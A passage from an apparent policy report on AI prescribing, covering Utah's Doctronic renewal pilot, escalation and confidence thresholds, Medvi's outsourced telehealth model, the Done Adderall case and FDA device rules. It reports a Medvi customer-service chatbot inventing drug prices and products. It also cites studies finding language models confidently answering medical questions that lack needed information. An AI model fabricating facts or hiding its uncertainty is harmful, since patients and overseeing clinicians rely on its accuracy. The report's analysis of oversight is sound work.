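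Chen and Gale, two of the trial's authors, report in *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology* (2026) that most doctors and patients let the AI prescribe, although they could change or decline its recommendation. The paper doesn't give the number of vetoes. Even a very low number would be ambiguous, since doctors may accept a recommendation because it is good or because accepting is the default.

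The main outcome was severe graft-versus-host disease within 100 days. Because the trial had no comparison group, it was better suited to testing whether people would accept such a system than whether patients did better with it. A randomised trial should show whether patients do better. The registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2026) lists 438 planned participants and dates of June 2026 to June 2028.

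daGOAT is very different from a chatbot that renews prescriptions. It doesn't interview anyone, and it takes its data from hospital records rather than from patients' answers. It chooses among three options for a single drug, while the patients are under close medical care. Researchers can also compare its predictions with what happens to patients over the next few weeks, whereas the harm from a bad lisinopril renewal may appear much later or go unnoticed.

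The trial also didn't test escalation, because doctors could review every prescription and the algorithm did not have to decide which ones they should see. It therefore provides very little evidence about what would happen if doctors saw only the cases an AI chose to send them. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Prescribe Cancer Drugs and Perform Other Tasks*, Chen and Gale describe AI as a co-pilot, with the oncologist responsible for accepting, changing or rejecting each recommendation.

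### When the AI doesn't realise it should stop

*When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested five language models on medical questions and found that they often stayed highly confident even when a question left out information they needed to answer it. Models with freely downloadable weights were severely overconfident. Proprietary models were better calibrated and abstained more often, but they still frequently gave wrong answers with high confidence. The MedAbstain benchmark, described in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), tests for the same weakness by removing key details from multiple-choice questions and giving the model the option not to answer.

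*OmniMed-Jev* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that models rarely abstain when it matters clinically. It also warns that a model can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for uncommon conditions. This is a serious problem for escalation, because patients with these conditions are among those who most need a doctor. The tests in these papers didn't involve prescription renewals, and newer models may do better, but a company should test whether its AI stops when it should, not assume that it does.

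Abstaining can also affect the doctor who takes over. According to *OmniMed-Jev*, Jabbour and colleagues found in 2025 that clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians working without a model. Perhaps some of them took the abstention as a sign that there was nothing to find. The finding raises a concern about LaRocco and colleagues' proposal to show no recommendation when the AI doesn't know enough. It might help to tell the doctor why the AI stopped, for example "no potassium result since 2024", but that would also need testing.

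Even perfect calibration would not reveal what a patient has left out. Suppose the man on lisinopril takes ibuprofen every day and doesn't mention it. His answers look the same as those of hundreds of patients who don't take it, so the AI assigns his case the same high confidence as theirs. That confidence may be right on average, but it is much too high for him. *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) argues that a reliable system should refer a patient whose kidney function has recently deteriorated or who has started another medicine. But it can do so only if the information it receives includes the laboratory result or the new medicine.

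Some missing information is easier to deal with because the AI can ask for it. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) considers models that can request more evidence as well as decide a case or hand it over. An AI could ask every patient specifically about painkillers, which takes almost no time, or require a recent blood test before it renews certain drugs. Such rules, like Utah's hard stops, apply even when the AI is confident.

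If a company calibrates its AI's confidence score against the decisions of reviewing doctors, the score will be too high wherever the doctors tend to miss the same errors as the AI. Utah's agreement rates have the same weakness.

### The incentive to escalate less

In the earlier example, escalating costs $20 and prevents $300 of harm on average, so it is clearly worthwhile for patients. But the company pays the $20, while most of the harm may fall on the patient, the patient's insurer or a hospital. If the company expects to pay for only 5% of the harm, escalating saves it $15, which is less than the $20 it spends. It does better financially by not escalating whenever it expects to pay for less than about 7% of the harm. How much it would pay depends on liability law.

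Doctronic's prices may give it a financial reason to escalate too few cases. If the free video visit for an escalated patient costs the company $20, the visit uses up the $4 fees from five renewals. If it charged its usual $39 for the visit, it might have the opposite incentive and escalate too many. Doctronic may have good reasons to tune its AI to approve more renewals, as it has said it could. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company was removing needless escalations or cutting costs at patients' expense.

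A company can get the same result without changing the threshold by updating to a more confident model. LaRocco and colleagues also worry about commercial influence over which drugs an AI prescribes, since a developer may have ties to drug companies.

The state could set the confidence threshold for each group of drugs and require approval for any change to it. The company would report every month what share of cases the AI hands to a doctor, and a sudden drop after a model update would prompt an investigation. Independent doctors could also review a random sample of the cases that only just cleared the threshold. If the AI makes more errors when it is less confident, they should find more errors this way than in an ordinary sampling audit of the same size.

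### How much autonomy would be left

LaRocco and colleagues argue that their minimum conditions for safety remove much of what people usually mean by autonomy. In their view, an AI that stops when it is unsure, brings in doctors and records its reasons is closer to a heavily supervised decision-support tool. They don't see this as a flaw, because they think an AI shouldn't have more autonomy than those conditions allow.

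*Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, an editorial on pharmacists' role in overseeing AI, takes a similar view. It accepts that the evidence may support supervised use in selected settings, but not independent decisions about medicines. Mesko is more optimistic and wants to give AI as much autonomy as the evidence justifies, starting with routine renewals and a few low-risk treatments.

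The argument for little autonomy is convincing for the cases that the AI escalates, but there could be many others. At Doctronic's escalation rate of 28%, 720 of every 1,000 patients could get their renewals without waiting for anyone. Even if a stricter threshold doubled the number of escalations, 440 still could. That would be a substantial gain for patients and would give the AI a great deal of autonomy.

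Some evidence also suggests that AI can be accurate enough for this. Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* describes a test in which an agent called MIRA ordered 468 medicines and got the indication and safety checks right for 99.8% of them, or all but about one. If its true error rate is 0.2% and a $20 review would remove 60% of the errors, reviewing every order is worthwhile only when an error would do more than about $17,000 of harm. An error with an acne cream or an antihistamine would usually do less. With so few orders, however, the true error rate could be as high as about 1%, and the test doesn't show how MIRA would do with patients at home who forget to mention things.

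One respondent to LaRocco and colleagues' survey pointed out that renewal requests also let clinicians keep track of how often patients come in and when they are due for a check-up, a benefit that an error count doesn't measure. An AI that handled the easy requests would need to send this information to the patient's doctor, and some patients don't have one.

On balance, an AI could reasonably renew many low-risk drugs alone, mainly because the drugs are safe and the rules exclude risky patients. The AI's confidence score adds little for vitamin E, where mistakes hardly matter. Nor can the score justify letting the AI renew apixaban alone, because nobody has shown that it is accurate enough. The score could help most with drugs of intermediate risk, such as lisinopril and metformin, as long as the AI has the blood results. LaRocco and colleagues' conditions are worth insisting on for these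 drugs, and a company that met those conditions could earn considerably more autonomy for its AI than they expect.

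## Medvi: a telehealth company with two employees

Doctronic built its own prescribing AI and has its own doctors review it, but an online seller of medicines can rent almost everything it needs from other companies. The Los Angeles entrepreneur Matthew Gallagher built Medvi this way. Its main products are compounded GLP-1s, weight-loss drugs that a pharmacy mixes instead of supplying the manufacturer's approved version. According to *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026), the newspaper profiled Medvi on 2 April 2026 and reported that it had two full-time employees, Gallagher and his brother Elliot, and projected sales of $1.8 billion for the year.

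Several media outlets concluded that AI had made possible the one-person billion-dollar company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted, although Medvi also employs its founder's brother. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* recommends more scepticism. Nothing on the public record shows an AI prescribing Medvi's drugs. Licensed people at other companies prescribe them, under arrangements that outsiders can only partly reconstruct.

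### What AI did and what contractors did

Gallagher told the Times that he used ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to build the company, along with Midjourney and Runway, which generate images and video. AI helped with software, marketing and customer service. According to eWeek's *Man Turns $20K and AI Tools Into a $1.8B Telehealth Business*, he started with $20,000 and had 300 customers in the first month. By the end of 2025 he had 250,000 customers, and revenue for the year was $401 million. About 16% of that was profit, compared with 5.5% at Hims & Hers, a competitor with more than 2,400 employees.

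The small staff caused some problems. The customer service chatbot made up drug prices and described products that Medvi didn't sell. When a website update broke the checkout, Gallagher had to run home from a hike to fix it alone. These commercial problems were much less serious than a wrong dose would be. But patients also use customer service to report side effects, and a chatbot that invents products could presumably mishandle those reports too.

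The count of two employees also leaves out most of the people who do the work. Medvi pays contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies. Two other companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, handle the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance. Medvi states on its website that OpenLoop's clinicians "retain the decision to prescribe". Buntz doesn't describe what software, if any, sorts patients' answers before a clinician reads them, so AI may play some part in the decision, but there is no evidence that it makes the decision.

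### From the advertisement to the parcel

Suppose a woman sees an advertisement for Medvi on Facebook. It may come from an affiliate, an outside marketer paid for each customer it sends. Gallagher told Business Insider that "maybe 30%" of the company's advertising came through affiliates. The woman follows the link and fills in a questionnaire. Nearly all telehealth visits begin with one, which asks about the customer's medical history and the medicines that interest them, according to Perrone (2026), *Telehealth companies keep exposing their customers' medical data. What should they do?*

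A clinician then decides whether to prescribe, and can first ask the patient for more information or arrange a call. But ConsumerAffairs' *MEDVi Reviews* notes that patients can get a prescription "with or without meeting with a provider". Without a meeting, the clinician may know only what the patient has typed. EMARKETER's *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer* mentions numerous people who report that entering a false weight can trigger approval. These are customers' accounts, not test results, but a clinician who has never seen the patient would find such a lie hard to catch, and Utah's prescribing AIs have the same weakness.

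If the clinician approves, the order goes to a compounding pharmacy, which mixes the drug and posts it to her.

| Step | Who does it for Medvi | Licence needed | Main regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Medvi, its agencies and affiliates | None | FDA, Federal Trade Commission |
| Sales and customer service | Medvi and its contractors | None | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general |
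| Prescribing | Clinicians at outside companies | Medical or nursing licence | State medical and nursing boards |
| Compounding and dispensing | Outside pharmacies | Pharmacy licences | State pharmacy boards, FDA |

Accounts differ on who Medvi's contractors are. ConsumerAffairs lists Beluga Health and Belmar Pharma Solutions as its partners, not OpenLoop and CareValidate. A promotional article on Webull about Medvi's erectile dysfunction product describes Medvi as a platform that neither prescribes nor dispenses, separate from the licensed medical group and the pharmacy. It is also unclear whether OpenLoop employs its clinicians or engages them as independent contractors. A patient who wanted to complain about a prescription would first have to find out who was responsible for it.

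The prescriber's signature matters more here than for lisinopril, because it may also determine whether the pharmacy can legally make the drug. Federal law generally bars pharmacies from compounding copies of approved drugs, with exceptions that include shortages. The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025. Many sellers then switched to "personalised" versions with an added ingredient such as vitamin B12. On 1 April 2026 the FDA said that such a mixture may still count as a copy unless the prescriber documents a significant difference for the particular patient. A seller with hundreds of thousands of customers therefore has a strong interest in clinicians who will document such a difference routinely, even though the exception assumes they consider each patient separately.

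### The FDA's warning letter

On 20 February 2026, six weeks before the Times profile, the FDA sent warning letters to 30 telehealth companies that sold compounded GLP-1s. Moon, Alkire and Close list Medvi among them. The FDA told Medvi that the website medvi.io falsely suggested that Medvi compounded the drugs itself. It also said that phrases such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®" falsely implied that the FDA had approved or evaluated the products. These claims made the drugs "misbranded", and the FDA warned that it could seize them or seek an injunction if Medvi didn't correct the violations.

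Medvi was one target of a broad FDA campaign. In its announcement, the agency listed the same two faults as the main violations across all 30 letters and said it had sent thousands of letters about misleading drug advertising in six months. FDA's *Viv Health, Inc. dba VIV RX* (2026), a letter from the same day, was also based on a December 2025 review of the company's website. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reported that the agency sent 25 more letters to telehealth companies in June.

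None of the reported accusations concerned the use of AI or how clinicians chose whom to treat. This doesn't clear Medvi's prescribing. The FDA told the company that the agency's list of violations might be incomplete, and it traditionally leaves the practice of medicine to the states. A regulator can find false claims by reading a website, but it can't tell from the site whether a doctor read a patient's answers.

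Gallagher replied in a statement on 8 April. He said that medvi.io belonged to an affiliate whose text was out of date, that Medvi's real address was medvi.org, and that his company "has never received a letter from the FDA". Harrison Dupré examines the statement in detail in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*.

An affiliate may well have run medvi.io, but the FDA addressed the letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi" at an address in Delaware. Harrison Dupré adds that the site earlier had no affiliate disclaimer and directed enquiries to a medvi.org email address. In December 2025, when the FDA reviewed medvi.io, the medvi.org homepage showed the same Medvi-branded bottles that the FDA called misleading. Medvi did not answer questions about who the affiliate was or when it had taken over the site.

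### Invented doctors and patients

The clearest evidence of AI being misused at Medvi comes from its marketing. On 3 April, Buntz searched Meta's public ad library for "medvi" and found more than 5,000 active advertisements, many of them under the names of doctors who apparently do not exist. The page for one, "Dr. Robert Whitworth", gave a street address in Montana that doesn't seem to exist. Another used the name "Professor Albust Dongledore". Business Insider traced a third to an Angolan phone number. After its reporters questioned Gallagher, the number of active advertisements fell to about 2,800.

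In May 2025 the news site Futurism reported that Medvi's website showed before-and-after photographs of supposed patients, made by using AI to put new faces on old pictures from the internet. Gallagher admitted to the Times that the first version of the site had used such photographs. The Times reported that the practice had ended, but Harrison Dupré found that it had not.

Some of the doctors on Medvi's site were real, but at least one told Futurism that he had no connection with Medvi and asked the company to remove him. Medvi removed two others on 10 April, after Buntz had asked them for comment.

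Gallagher argued in his defence that advertisers have always used actors and stock photographs of doctors. Medvi also disclosed at the bottom of its site that people in its advertisements "may be actors or AI portraying doctors". His argument is reasonable for an unnamed model in a white coat, since few people mistake the model for their own physician. An invented doctor with a name, a title and a personal page is more deceptive, because the customer has reason to think that this person holds a licence and could lose it. Gallagher said in the April statement that Medvi had only "recently become aware" of advertisements with possibly AI-generated doctors and had since prohibited them.

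AI has made advertisements very cheap to produce, but somebody still has to check them. With two employees, the company would have struggled to police its advertisements even if it had wanted to. Looking at 5,000 of them for one minute each takes 83 hours, and affiliates can post new ones every day.

### The lawsuits

Customers have sued over different parts of the chain, and Medvi is not always the defendant. In November 2025 a customer from North Carolina filed a class action in federal court in Delaware against OpenLoop and a compounding pharmacy, Triad Rx, over tirzepatide tablets allegedly bought through Medvi. Tirzepatide is a large molecule that digestive enzymes destroy, and the complaint describes the tablets as having "no demonstrated mechanism of absorption or efficacy". It claims fraud and racketeering, and alleges that Medvi was one of at least a dozen nearly identical storefronts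 that OpenLoop supplied.

The claims about the tablets are unproven. If they are true, the problem is more serious than anything in the FDA's letter, because licensed clinicians would have prescribed a product that could not work and a licensed pharmacy would have made it. Licensing would have failed to protect the patient at both steps.

Two other cases name Medvi but concern its marketing. In one, filed in May 2025 under the federal law on unwanted calls and texts, Medvi failed to appear in court, and the plaintiff later dropped the case. In the other, filed in California on 20 March 2026, the plaintiff accuses Medvi of benefiting from affiliates' spam. The plaintiff seeks $1,000 for each unlawful email on behalf of at least 100,000 people, or at least $100 million in total. That case and the one against OpenLoop were at an early stage in April 2026. By early December, there seem to have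 been no widely reported rulings in either case or further FDA action against Medvi.

### Why no regulator sees the whole chain

Most states ban the corporate practice of medicine, and the ban ought to help here. It forbids companies without a medical licence to practise medicine or, in stricter versions, to control doctors' clinical decisions. The reasoning is that a doctor who takes orders from investors may put sales ahead of patients. States vary widely in how strictly they apply the rule.

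Companies commonly comply by splitting the business in two. A doctor owns a professional corporation, which employs the clinicians and is responsible for the medicine. A management services organisation, which anyone may own, provides the software, marketing and billing for a fee. This can work well, since most doctors don't want to run a billing department. But the management company may choose the doctor who owns the practice, take most of the revenue, and keep the right to make the doctor sell at any time, which leaves the doctor a "straw owner" with little real power.

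In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) adopted a report on outside influence over clinical decisions. *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence*, a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy, sets out the report's tests for whether a doctor genuinely owns a practice. The doctor should be licensed in the state where the practice operates and take an active part in its clinical or management work. They should also have the final say over clinical policies, hiring and firing, contracts with insurers and the distribution of profits. The report treats limits on patient numbers or visit time as evidence of improper interference if they prevent doctors from giving adequate care. It also urges boards and other state agencies to pursue the companies that impose such conditions instead of mainly punishing the doctors who work under them.

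That last recommendation is the most useful one for a company like Medvi, but medical boards will find it hard to carry out because their main power is over people with licences. FSMB asks the boards to work with attorneys general and legislatures, and to consider whether management companies should have to register. States don't have to follow this advice. The American Medical Association (AMA) took a stricter position in June, with a policy that doctors should own, govern and clinically control their practices.

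Even these proposals don't fit Medvi well. As far as the public record shows, it neither owns nor manages a medical practice, but buys the services of companies that provide one. A register of management companies could therefore list OpenLoop and leave Medvi out. Yet Medvi decides how much to advertise, which products to offer and what to promise, so it influences how many questionnaires reach the clinicians each day. It could also take its business elsewhere if the clinicians refused too many customers. There is no evidence that Medvi has done this, but its contractors would know that it could.

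The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, comes closest to overseeing the whole transaction. According to Perrone, its lawsuit against Hims & Hers alleges that the company disclosed health data, enrolled customers automatically in recurring prescriptions and bypassed real-time consultations with doctors. Hims disputes the claims. The Commission can sue a company that has no clinical licence, but the suit comes after customers have taken the medicine, and the Commission has no authority over who may prescribe.

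Utah's regulators know more about Doctronic than any single regulator seems to know about Medvi, because Doctronic's agreement with the state makes it answerable to one office for the whole process. A conventional telehealth company needs no such agreement because a human signs each prescription, and the law treats that signature as evidence that somebody has thought about the patient.

### Done: a signature every 30 seconds

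That assumption failed at Done, a Californian telehealth company that sold treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) by monthly subscription. In November 2025 a jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of illegally distributing controlled substances, conspiring to distribute them, and conspiring to commit health care fraud. It also convicted the founder of conspiring to obstruct justice. On 7 July 2026 a judge sentenced the founder to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each $1 million.

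According to the Justice Department's account of the evidence, in IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026), Done got more than 37 million Adderall pills prescribed. It spent over $40 million on social media advertising, limited first visits to half the usual length, and pressed clinicians to prescribe stimulants to patients they did not believe had ADHD. It fired clinicians who refused to take part, or did not hire them. Newsome, in *ADHD Undone*, notes that Done paid clinicians by the refill and not by the visit. Some earned up to $60,000 a month by signing a prescription every 30 seconds.

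Patients rarely needed a second appointment. An "auto-refill" feature sent the prescriber an automatic message saying that the patient wanted more, and the prescriber signed the refill. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Prescribers kept authorising Adderall for people in involuntary psychiatric care and for people who had died. Three mothers testified that they had begged the company to stop supplying their children.

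Brody personally prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 patients without evaluating any of them or opening a single record. That is about 60 pills each, or a month's supply at two a day. At 30 seconds a signature, signing one prescription for every patient would have taken about 55 hours. At his sentencing, he told the judge, "I relied too heavily on my own judgment" (Maxwell, 2026, *SF Telehealth CEO Gets Six Years In Prison, $1 Million Fine*), though he had signed the prescriptions without looking at the patients' records.

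On paper, Done had prior review, as Utah's pilots do in their first phase. Doctors in the trials of AI advice often missed errors even when they were trying to catch them, and Done's pay system rewarded its prescribers for not trying. If an AI had written the automatic messages and included a fluent paragraph on why each patient should continue, the prescribers' signatures would have looked more respectable but been no better evidence of careful review.

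National pharmacy chains began to block Done's prescriptions over safety concerns, and the company set up a second entity to get round the blocks. The Justice Department's *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme* identifies this entity as a Florida medical practice, which a grand jury charged along with Done in December 2025. The blocked prescriptions had come from clinicians at another affiliate, "purportedly owned by Brody". The wording suggests that Brody owned it in name only, though the charges against the companies are allegations. The chains could act partly because they didn't depend on Done for business. A pharmacy that gets its orders through a seller's own contractors has more to lose by refusing them.

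The comparison between Done and Medvi has limits. Nothing public suggests that the clinicians at Medvi's contractors sign prescriptions every 30 seconds or that anyone pays them to. GLP-1s are not controlled substances, so prosecutors could not charge someone who prescribed them carelessly with drug trafficking, as they did Done's leaders, who went to prison. Regulators would have to use weaker and slower tools, and even the Done convictions came more than three years after the press first scrutinized the company.

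### Duties that would reach a company this small

Many of the usual safeguards, such as compliance departments and internal ethics committees, are designed for large organisations and mean little in a company of two. Duties attached to each prescription are harder to escape because they grow with sales rather than staff. They should bind the company named in the advertisement as well as its contractors. Otherwise that company could answer questions about a prescription as Medvi answered the FDA's letter, by pointing to somebody else.

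One such duty would be to name a clinical head, a doctor licensed in the states where the company sells, who approves the questionnaire and the rules for prescribing. Medical boards would then have someone to question and, if necessary, discipline. A title alone isn't enough, since Brody had one at Done. The clinical head would need the powers that FSMB expects of a genuine owner, including the power to stop sales of a product, and should not be paid by volume. States would also have to limit how many companies one doctor can head, or a dozen storefronts might name the same doctor.

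A caseload limit would address the pressure more directly. If each of Medvi's 250,000 customers at the end of 2025 needed one prescribing decision a year, and each decision took five minutes, the work would occupy about ten full-time clinicians. At 30 seconds per decision, one clinician could do it all. (These figures are illustrative, and Medvi's contractors may well spend longer.) The limit would have to cover everything a clinician signs for every company, because a network like OpenLoop's can spread one person's work across many brands, and no single company would see the total. States would probably need separate limits for first prescriptions and renewals, since a renewal for a stable patient takes less time.

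Records of review time would cost the least of the three and are the best place to start. Prescribing software can log when a clinician opens a file, which parts they look at and when they sign. At Done, such a log would have exposed Brody within days if anyone outside the company had received it. Time alone is weak evidence of care, since a clinician can leave a file open without reading it. But a clinician who never opens the record has not reviewed it, however good the software is. Contractors could send the logs to the state board every month, with refusal rates for each brand, and the board could investigate the clinicians who sign fastest and refuse least.

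FSMB may apply some of these ideas to AI. It has set up a separate group to draft guidelines for state boards, with particular emphasis on AI tools that do clinical work with little or no direct supervision by a doctor (FSMB, 2026). The same log would be useful there, because a board needs to know whether anybody opened the file, regardless of whether a questionnaire or an AI filled it in.

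## Medical device law: whether a prescribing AI needs approval as a product

A medical board can discipline a doctor but has little power over software. The FDA can keep an unsafe medical product off the market and has regulated some medical software for many years. If a prescribing AI counts as a medical device, its maker would typically need FDA authorisation before offering it to patients, even in a pilot. Whether it counts depends largely on how much of the decision a doctor still makes.

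### How software can escape the device rules

In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is generally a device. Congress made an exception in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act, for some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exception. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

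1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or sensors, or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

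This guidance is not binding. The FDA revised it on 6 January 2026, the day Utah announced the Doctronic pilot, and made a minor correction on 29 January. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute and held back useful software.

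Under the revised guidance, software that gives a doctor only one recommendation fails the third criterion if its output amounts to a specific instruction. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is a program that names a particular antibiotic for the doctor to consider. The STAT opinion article *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) warned that many generative AI tools, including some that suggest diagnoses or take a patient's history, could now reach clinics without FDA vetting.

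### Applying the criteria to a renewal

The same agent can meet the criteria under prior review and fail them under a sampling audit:

| Criterion | A doctor approves every renewal | Doctors audit a sample |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Probably met | Probably met |
| Uses medical information | Met | Met |
| Gives recommendations to a professional | Met, or covered by the FDA's leniency | Not met |
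| Professional can review the basis | Depends on what the doctor sees | Not met |

The man on lisinopril gives the agent his answers, his pharmacy record and perhaps one potassium result, all of which the FDA treats as medical information. The photograph of his pill bottle is a slight complication, because the FDA's definition of a medical image includes any image acquired for a medical purpose. But its examples are scans and images of skin and tissue, which have little in common with a photograph of a printed label.

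Sensor data would be a bigger problem. The FDA counts hourly pulse readings as a pattern, so an agent that monitored him through a wearable device would fail the first criterion and count as a device itself, even though the extra data might make the agent safer.

Nolla's acne AI seems to fail the first criterion, because it assesses a scan of the patient's face and the FDA counts dermatology images as medical images. Having two doctors approve each prescription does not change this, because software has to meet all four criteria.

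Under prior review, a renewal agent can meet the third criterion fairly easily. It recommends renewing the lisinopril, and a doctor decides. If renewal is the only reasonable option, the FDA's leniency applies. If a doctor might reasonably change the dose or order a blood test first, it would be legally safer for the agent to list those options too.

Under a sampling audit, no doctor receives a recommendation in 90 to 95% of cases. A pharmacist sees every order and counts as a health care professional under the FDA's definition, but receives an order rather than advice and usually can't see the patient's answers. The FDA also requires that the software is not intended to replace the professional's judgement, and an autonomous agent is intended to replace it. Retrospective review fails too, because the doctor sees the decision only after it has taken effect.

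The fourth criterion is hard to meet even under prior review. The FDA recommends that the doctor get a plain description of how the developers built and tested the software, what data they used, what information it needs, and what is missing for this patient. A note such as "no potassium result since 2024" would therefore help the doctor and also strengthen the company's legal position. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that ranks treatments for depression without giving the doctor the full studies behind the ranking or identifying which of them best match the patient. An agent that applies a published guideline step by step could probably meet the criterion, but this would be much harder for a language model that draws on all its training data.

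But the criterion only requires that the software be intended to let a doctor review the basis for its advice, and the doctor may never do so. The FDA discusses automation bias and excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption, since a hurried user has no time to consider other information. A renewal is seldom urgent, but the reviewer can still be in a hurry. The prescribers at Done could have opened their patients' records and often didn't. A renewal agent could escape FDA review because a doctor signs each order, even though the trials of AI advice suggest that the doctor will miss many of its errors.

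Doctronic's plan from the start to move to a sampling audit weakens its case for the exception. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) quotes a description of its system as one that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow". The chatbot also talks to patients, and the FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device. The company has an arguable case in the pilot's first phase, but after that the agent would be a device under the FDA's reading of the law.

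### The dispute over Doctronic

In a 2026 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, professors Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen accept that autonomous renewals could help patients in narrowly defined situations. But they ask whether Doctronic should have sought FDA authorisation for its AI as a device, according to a summary in University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*. Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, a letter from 11 organisations, cites them and Mello for the view that autonomous prescribing systems are probably devices.

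Their other objection would apply even if the FDA cleared the software. Gerke argues in University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Autonomous AI-based drug prescribing rife with potential problems* that the plain meaning of "practitioner licensed by law", the term for who must authorise a prescription, is a licensed human. If that is right, drugs dispensed on an AI's authority alone would be misbranded, which can carry civil or criminal penalties. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill in Congress, would extend the wording to some FDA-authorised AI.

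The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies that its agreements cover only state rules and do not affect the FDA's authority over software and devices. This is correct, but it gives Doctronic little protection because, as Gerke points out, a company can comply fully with its Utah contract and still break federal law.

On the need for a licensed practitioner, the Office says that a doctor approves every renewal "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". Medicine has precedents for this. Nurses give vaccines under standing orders, and pharmacists in some states supply contraceptives under a statewide protocol. In both cases, though, a licensed person applies the protocol to the patient and can notice when it doesn't fit. A court might accept that a doctor can authorise thousands of renewals in advance, but Gerke's reading seems the more natural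 one. The question hardly matters while a doctor still approves every order directly, but it will become pressing as soon as any group of drugs moves to the second phase.

Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. They would not tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission, and Oskowitz said they try not to get "too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side". Their argument has some merit, because doctors normally decide whether a patient should stay on lisinopril, and the FDA has traditionally stayed out of such decisions. But it has done so on the understanding that a licensed person makes them. If a product could leave the FDA's jurisdiction by taking over more of the doctor's work, the most autonomous software would get the least federal review.

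### What the FDA has cleared and proposed

The FDA could settle much of this dispute but has not. Gerke noted that the agency had taken no enforcement action over the Utah pilot and might choose to ignore it. LaRocco and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the FDA had not cleared any autonomous prescribing service, and no clearance seems to have been publicly reported since.

The product closest to a prescribing AI is UpDoc, an app for people with type 2 diabetes that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Patients talk to it by voice or text, and it tells them how to adjust their insulin. According to the FDA's decision summary, a clinician first sets a treatment plan for each patient, with instructions for changing the dose. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that a fixed algorithm works out the dose and the language model only handles the conversation. So the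 same answers should always lead to the same dose, as long as the language model records them correctly.

UpDoc's clearance suggests that an AI that acts between a patient's appointments can pass device review. It doesn't suggest that a system like Doctronic's would pass, because UpDoc carries out a plan that a doctor made for one patient, whereas Doctronic's AI decides whether a doctor's plan should continue. A renewal agent could copy part of UpDoc's design by using a language model to conduct the interview and fixed rules to approve the renewal.

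The FDA has also created a way for some companies to start without authorisation. Its TEMPO pilot, announced on 5 December 2025, exempts them from the usual premarket requirements while they collect data from real patients. Jones Day's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices* explains that the pilot is tied to a Medicare payment model for chronic disease, and the news site MedTech Dive reports that it includes devices based on generative AI. TEMPO resembles Utah's scheme, except that the exemption comes from the agency that enforces the federal rule.

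On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper states that it is not guidance, changes no policy and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses, but it does show how the agency is thinking. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper names prescribing a medicine as an "action-taking" function of a device. That is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's view that its AI is simply practising medicine.

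The paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would count as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with the same supervision. Under this scheme, Doctronic's AI would become riskier once its prescriptions no longer needed prior review, and apixaban would need much stronger evidence than vitamin E, although Utah's contract gave both drugs the same three phases.

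The paper bases its testing method on medical training. A device would first take something like a board exam and then go through something like supervised practice. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas for the exam, including whether the AI escalates when it should, whether it is overconfident, and whether it can adjust doses for weight and kidney function. Sending either too many or too few patients to a doctor would count against it.

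For the supervised practice, the paper suggests five kinds of evidence, depending on the risk:

- testing the device on information from past patients
- "shadow deployment", in which the AI makes decisions about current patients that nobody acts on
- interviews with actors trained to play patients
- clinicians' judgements of its work on real cases
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial

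Several of these would produce better evidence than Utah's gates do. Shadow deployment is a form of blinded review, and actors can play the rare patients who may never appear in a small pilot.

In 2026 the AMA also called for the FDA to oversee generative AI according to risk, protecting patients while supporting responsible innovation. The FDA's two lines of risk fit that aim. It is harder to decide how much a company should have to prove before its first patient and how much it may prove later.

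### Is device review too slow for software that keeps changing?

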